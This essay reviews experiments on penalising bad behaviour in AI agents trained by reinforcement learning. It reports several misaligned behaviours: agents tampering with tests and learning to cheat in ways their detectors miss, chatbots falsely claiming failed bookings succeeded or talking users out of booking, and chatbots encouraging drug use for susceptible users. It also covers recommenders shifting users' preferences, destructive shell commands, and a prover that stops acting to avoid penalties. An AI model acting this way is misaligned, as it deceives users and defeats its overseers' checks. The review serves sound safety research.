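
An AI agent that phones a bank for a customer might settle a billing dispute but call outside business hours. If its developers reward it only for settling the dispute, nothing in its training discourages calling outside those hours. In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) added a program that checks each action against fixed rules. The program subtracts a penalty, λ, from the reward when an action breaks a rule, and adds a credit when the agent does what a rule requires, such as reading a file before overwriting it.

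In their training method, the model attempts each task several times and becomes more likely to repeat what it did in attempts that earned an above-average reward. Without a penalty, the rewards are all equal if every attempt fails, and the model learns nothing. Suppose four attempts to fix a program all fail, and one of them also deletes a database. With λ = 1, the rewards are 0, 0, 0 and −1, averaging −0.25. Training then discourages the deletion, even though the model still can't fix the program.

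Li and Shi tested this on TerminalBench, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands into a computer. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, five times with penalties for destructive commands and five times with a reward for success alone.

| | Reward for success only | With penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 12.2% | 9.7% |
| Violations per attempt | 3.71 | 0.66 |
| Productive actions per attempt | about 4 | about 13 |

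The penalised model broke the rules less than a fifth as often as the unpenalised one, and it did not achieve this by doing less. The difference in success between the two was smaller than the variation between runs.

Both versions failed at about nine tasks in ten, so this experiment can't tell us whether the penalties would make a more capable model succeed less often. Simulated tasks in system administration and customer service provided a better test, because the models could solve them. Models rewarded only for success broke a rule in nearly every attempt. The full method almost eliminated the violations and kept the success rate high in models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters.

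However, Li and Shi combined the penalties with credits for compliance and a few scripted examples of good behaviour, and gradually withdrew the penalties and credits once the model obeyed. Training with penalties but without the credits and examples did not reliably produce a model that both succeeded and followed the rules.

*RLVP* is a preprint, and Li works for Pine AI, a company whose agents make phone calls for customers. According to the paper's acknowledgements, a coding agent ran the experiments and wrote the paper while the researchers directed and reviewed the work. They have not yet tested the method on live phone calls, its intended use.

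### Penalties that stop a system from acting

In a separate experiment, Li and Shi trained a larger model to prove theorems, with software checking each step. They compared five ways of rewarding it and ran each three times. When they penalised only invalid steps and gave no reward for progress or for a finished proof, its success rate fell to essentially zero in all three runs. The model could avoid every penalty by not attempting a proof, just as the factory agent avoided leaks by declining every order. Li and Shi call this the inaction trap.

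Adding credits for good steps to this penalty led to full success in one run, but the other two runs still collapsed. All three schemes without a penalty kept working in every run. One of them rewarded any valid step, whether or not it helped prove the theorem, which made it easy to exploit. In this test, a penalty on its own did more damage than an exploitable reward.

From these and other results, Li and Shi draw four rules for designing penalties:

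1. Penalise specific bad actions that a program can check. An agent penalised for a lack of progress may avoid unproductive steps by taking no steps at all.
2. Keep rewarding the finished task, and never train on a penalty alone.
3. Pair each penalty with a credit for the action that obeys the rule, so that the model learns what to do instead.
4. Make sure that the model sometimes takes the right action early in training, and that it can't game the test for good or bad behaviour.

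One of their simulated tasks illustrates the first half of the fourth rule. The model had to read another file and request access before writing to a protected file. It never tried this, so it was never rewarded for it, and every method based only on rewards failed. The model learned the procedure from a single demonstration.

Rules can also be easy to check but irrelevant to the task. Li and Shi trained an agent to handle airline customers' requests, with general rules such as confirming before any risky action. The agent stopped taking risky actions, and its training reward soon collapsed. Rules derived from the airline's procedures, such as looking up a reservation before changing it, avoided the collapse. But a program can only check whether a change is allowed, not whether it is the one the customer wants, and no set of rules gave better results than rewarding success alone.

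A language model can judge such things, at least roughly. Li and Shi therefore replaced the rule-checking program with a copy of the model, which judged the model's actions. On tasks where they could compare the judge with the program, the judge flagged every violation, and only about 6% of its flags were wrong. Yet training with the judge left 0.94 violations per attempt, compared with 0.38 when training with the program, and the model trained with the judge never completed a task. Keeping the judge fixed during training made no difference.

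Li and Shi argue that a learned judge gives the model a new target to game, but they attribute this failure to the false accusations. The program's average success was 33%, but results varied so much that one of the three runs may have produced all the successes. On the airline tasks, the judge was much better than the rules at spotting failures after the fact, but training on its verdicts reduced success to zero. A judge may therefore be useful for auditing a model even if it is too unreliable to train one.

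### Penalising changes in what people want

No program can directly check whether a recommendation system has changed someone's preferences, so Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, penalised an estimate of the change. Their simulated users chose less randomly when they had particular preferences, which let the system achieve higher engagement. Like the bank-run forecaster, a system trained for long-term engagement could therefore gain by making people more predictable. It moved users' preferences from their original positions towards a single point.

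The penalty compares three values for each item a user chooses. Let r be its value to the user given their current preferences, and r₀ its value given their original preferences. The third value, rₙ, uses the preferences they would have developed if the system had shown them random items. Carroll and colleagues use random recommendations as a rough substitute for having no recommendation system. They trained the system to increase r + r₀ + rₙ, which is three times

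r − ⅓(r − r₀) − ⅓(r − rₙ)

Each gap's penalty therefore has one third the weight of engagement. The penalties work like an impact measure with two baselines, the starting state and an approximation of inaction.

Designers can't observe preferences, so Carroll and colleagues trained a neural network to infer them from 7,500 records of simulated users, each containing ten choices. The network predicted a user's next choice. Because the researchers assumed they knew roughly how preferences lead to choices, they could then use the network to simulate how people would respond to a new system. To find out how much the network's errors mattered, they trained some systems on the simulated users and others on the network's imitation of them.

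| Total value of the chosen items, judged by | Trained on users, no penalty | Trained on users, penalty | Trained on the imitation, no penalty | Trained on the imitation, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current preferences | 7.49 | 5.28 | 6.40 | 5.48 |
| Original preferences | −0.08 | 6.21 | −1.24 | 5.61 |
| Preferences after random items | −1.09 | 4.57 | −1.83 | 4.43 |

With the penalty, the system kept users much closer to both baselines. Engagement fell by 30% when the system trained on the users and by 14% when it trained on the imitation. Carroll and colleagues describe the 30% loss as slight, but a company that earns money from engagement might consider it significant.

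The penalised system trained on all three of these measures, so its higher scores on the last two don't prove that the measures capture manipulation. A system could also exploit the penalty, because it becomes a bonus for showing people what they used to like when the first gap is negative. The gap was negative after training on users, when the penalised system's items were worth 5.28 by people's current preferences and 6.21 by their earlier ones. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that nobody would want a system that actively kept people's preferences fixed.

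The imitation also made manipulation look less serious than it was. The system trained on it without a penalty had an estimated total of 7.17 across the three measures, but its real total was 3.36. The penalised system had an estimated total of 15.15 and a real total of 15.52. A designer who used the estimates would still have preferred the penalised system, but might have approved the unpenalised one if it had been the only candidate. The experiment involved no real people, and the researchers built the simulation so that changing preferences would benefit the system.

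### Cheating on the test

Destroying files did little to help the agents on TerminalBench succeed. Cheating, which researchers call reward hacking, is harder to discourage because it raises the score directly. A model that earns points when its code passes tests can write correct code or tamper with the tests, and tampering may be easier.

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with such a loophole. The model earned 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for code that compiled. The researchers penalised it whenever a detector reported cheating. One detector was a larger language model that read the answers, and the other was a small classifier that read Qwen3-4B's internal activity. They ran each version ten times.

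Most of the penalised runs still ended in cheating. With the language model as detector, the trained model solved only slightly more problems honestly than before training, and with the classifier it solved slightly fewer. Models learned to cheat in ways the detectors missed, especially when penalties were heavy or frequent.

Wong and colleagues then simulated detectors that were correct except for random errors 10% or 30% of the time. These worked as well as the real detectors or better, even when the real ones had been more accurate before training. A model can't exploit random errors, because they follow no pattern. With the 10% error rate, cheating scored about 0.8 points on average and an honest attempt about 1.25. A detector used to apply penalties therefore has to stay accurate as the model changes, and accuracy on examples collected beforehand doesn't guarantee this.

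Including easier problems in training also reduced cheating, with or without a detector. One likely reason is that honest attempts succeed more often on easy problems, so there is less to gain from cheating. Two other tasks involved a medical chatbot that could flatter patients by agreeing with their mistaken diagnoses and a biography writer that could invent facts. For these tasks, the researchers used what they had learned to design better detectors, some of which brought cheating down to its level before training.

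The size of the penalty also matters. Suppose a passing answer earns 1 point and a failing answer earns 0. With a penalty weight of λ = 0.5, a detected cheat still earns 0.5, so a model that can't solve a problem scores higher by cheating than by failing honestly. *HACKTRACE* (2026), which develops a detector of this kind, reports results for several weights. Without a penalty, between 82% and 91% of the passing answers were cheats. After 120 training steps with λ = 0.5, the share was 53% or 81%, depending on the detector. With λ = 1, it was between 30% and 39%. The lowest share in the comparison, 1.5%, came with λ = 10.

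A large penalty did not make up for a poor detector. With a large penalty (λ = 10), one detector that relied on simple features of the text lost most of its accuracy during training, and cheating rose again to 46% of passing answers. A better detector with a smaller penalty (λ = 1) eliminated cheating after longer training, while another penalty based on the same labelled examples left it at about 51%.

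### Alternatives to penalising the cheat

Wong and colleagues cite a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and others at Anthropic as evidence that models which learn to cheat can become misaligned more broadly. A developer might therefore try to change what the model learns from cheating instead of discouraging the cheating itself. In inoculation prompting, the developer tells the model during training to use the loophole and removes the instruction afterwards. The model can then learn that cheating is something it does when asked.

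*Countdown-Code* compared inoculation prompting with a fixed penalty and with filtering the training data. The model had learned to cheat from examples before it was trained with rewards. Inoculation prompting almost eliminated cheating once the instruction was removed, but honest performance fell early in training and only partly recovered. With the penalty, honest performance recovered and continued to improve. Removing every cheating example before the first stage of training kept cheating near zero throughout. All of these methods required some way to recognise cheating or measure true success, which the researchers had because they built the task.

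*Countdown-Code* doesn't establish whether penalising cheating or inoculation prompting produces a safer model. If the detector works, a penalty discourages cheating, but the model may learn only to avoid being caught. Inoculation prompting avoids that problem during training, but it depends on the model not cheating when nobody has asked it to.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* describes a method that doesn't require a detector. During training, an added term keeps the model's predictions about the words in the prompt close to those of the original model, without constraining its answers. In three tasks where ordinary training led to cheating rates of up to 100%, this kept the rate below 3% without reducing accuracy. The researchers found evidence that models learn to cheat partly by changing how they represent the task. The added term is also a penalty, but it penalises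 a change inside the model, so the designers don't have to define cheating or decide how heavily to penalise it.

### When another behaviour takes over

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied chatbots that learned from simulated users' ratings. In each round, the chatbots learned to imitate the best-rated sixteenth of their conversations and avoid the worst-rated sixteenth. They had started with safety training and rarely did anything harmful. Within a few rounds, they learned to encourage drug use and theft when users wanted encouragement, and to claim that a booking had succeeded when the booking system had returned an error.

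Even when only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the chatbot learned to recognise those users and encourage them harmfully, while behaving well with almost everyone else. An average over all users could easily hide the harmful behaviour.

The researchers first mixed ordinary safety examples into the training. This did little to reduce the harm, even when the examples made up 75% of the data, but it improved the chatbot's results on standard safety tests. They then used another language model to remove harmful conversations before the chatbot could learn from them. In one version, they kept the harmful conversations as examples to avoid, which is closer to a penalty. Filtering often helped, but no version worked best everywhere, and the benefits of keeping harmful conversations as examples to avoid and of using a more sensitive filter did not add up when the two were combined.

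In the booking task, filtering stopped the chatbot from learning to lie about failed bookings. Instead, the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such bad weather. A user who gave up on the trip would not discover the error, and the filter was less likely to detect the conversation as harmful. In conversations about personal problems and politics, the filter detected harmful material well and removed much of it, but the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from borderline examples that passed.

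Baldo and colleagues tried to penalise new behaviours as they appeared during training. Their counselling chatbot was trained using a reward model, a separate AI trained to predict which replies psychologists would prefer. Every five training steps, another language model checked 32 of the chatbot's replies for suspicious patterns and could add one to a list. Each listed pattern lowered a reply's score by 0.5 points. The system removed a penalty once it found no more examples of the pattern.

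A typical reply from the version trained without penalties contained more than four of the patterns that the other version had learned to penalise, compared with fewer than two in the penalised version. With penalties, rare patterns disappeared within a few steps, while the most common ones persisted at low rates until training ended. Without penalties, about 60% of replies also came to begin with "Okay", which the reward model apparently scored higher. This habit grew just as quickly in the penalised version until a penalty explicitly covered it.

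The unpenalised chatbot scored 3.69 at its best on an independent test of counselling quality and averaged 3.39 over the last quarter of training. The penalised chatbot reached 3.92 and averaged 3.84 over the same period, although the reward model rated the unpenalised one higher. Penalising a long and changing list of symptoms can therefore be worthwhile, even if the list is never complete. The researchers work mainly at the health company Sword Health and used private conversations and a private reward model, so others can't easily repeat the experiment.

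Baldo and colleagues retrained the reward model itself, adding about 15,000 examples to the original set of about 30,000. In the new examples, the better reply avoided the listed patterns. This retraining mostly led to different exploits, and a chatbot trained on the new reward model again improved at first and then got worse.

### What the cases have in common

These results depend partly on whether designers can check the bad act directly, whether it raises the main score, and whether the system has a close substitute for it.

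| Case | How designers detect it | Does it raise the score? | Close substitutes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destructive commands (Li and Shi) | Fixed rules | Apparently little | Some, but of little use | 82% fewer violations |
| Changed preferences (Carroll and colleagues) | Model of users | Yes | Fewer, because the penalty covers change in general | Smaller changes and less engagement |
| Tampering with tests (Wong and colleagues) | Fallible detectors | Yes | Other forms of cheating | Most runs still cheated with the basic detectors |
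| False booking claims (Williams and colleagues) | Language model | Yes | Talking users out of booking | The substitute replaced the lies |
| Stock phrases in counselling (Baldo and colleagues) | Language model | Yes | Many | Fewer patterns and better replies |

In the clearest success, the penalised act was easy to check and brought little benefit, so we can't tell from that case alone which feature mattered more. The experiments on cheating separate the two better because the researchers changed one thing at a time. When Wong and colleagues kept the same loophole but replaced the real detectors with ones that made random errors, cheating fell, so reliable detection helps even when the act benefits the model. Their results with easier problems suggest that the size of the gain matters too, though easier problems may also have changed what the model learned in other ways.

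The evidence about substitutes is weaker, since none of these experiments removed the substitutes and kept everything else the same. In the booking task, some chatbots discouraged users even without the filter, so filtering out the lies may have left discouragement as the most rewarding behaviour without making the chatbot more inclined to look for alternatives. In the counselling experiment, the new patterns may have exploited weaknesses that the reward model already had, or new ones introduced by retraining. The researchers could test this by checking whether the original reward model also favoured the new patterns.

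Some penalised patterns persisted at low rates, and the reason is also unclear. The judge might have missed some examples, the 0.5-point penalty might have been too small to outweigh the benefit, or the chatbot might have produced the patterns occasionally by chance. Raising λ would help if the penalty was too small, but not if the judge missed examples.

We also don't know how far the successful penalties generalise. Li and Shi tested their models on new examples of the simulated tasks, but with the same kinds of rule as in training. A model would behave well in those tests whether it had learned to avoid damage or only to avoid the listed commands. Researchers could find out which it had learned by giving it access to a new command that destroys files but that no rule has penalised.
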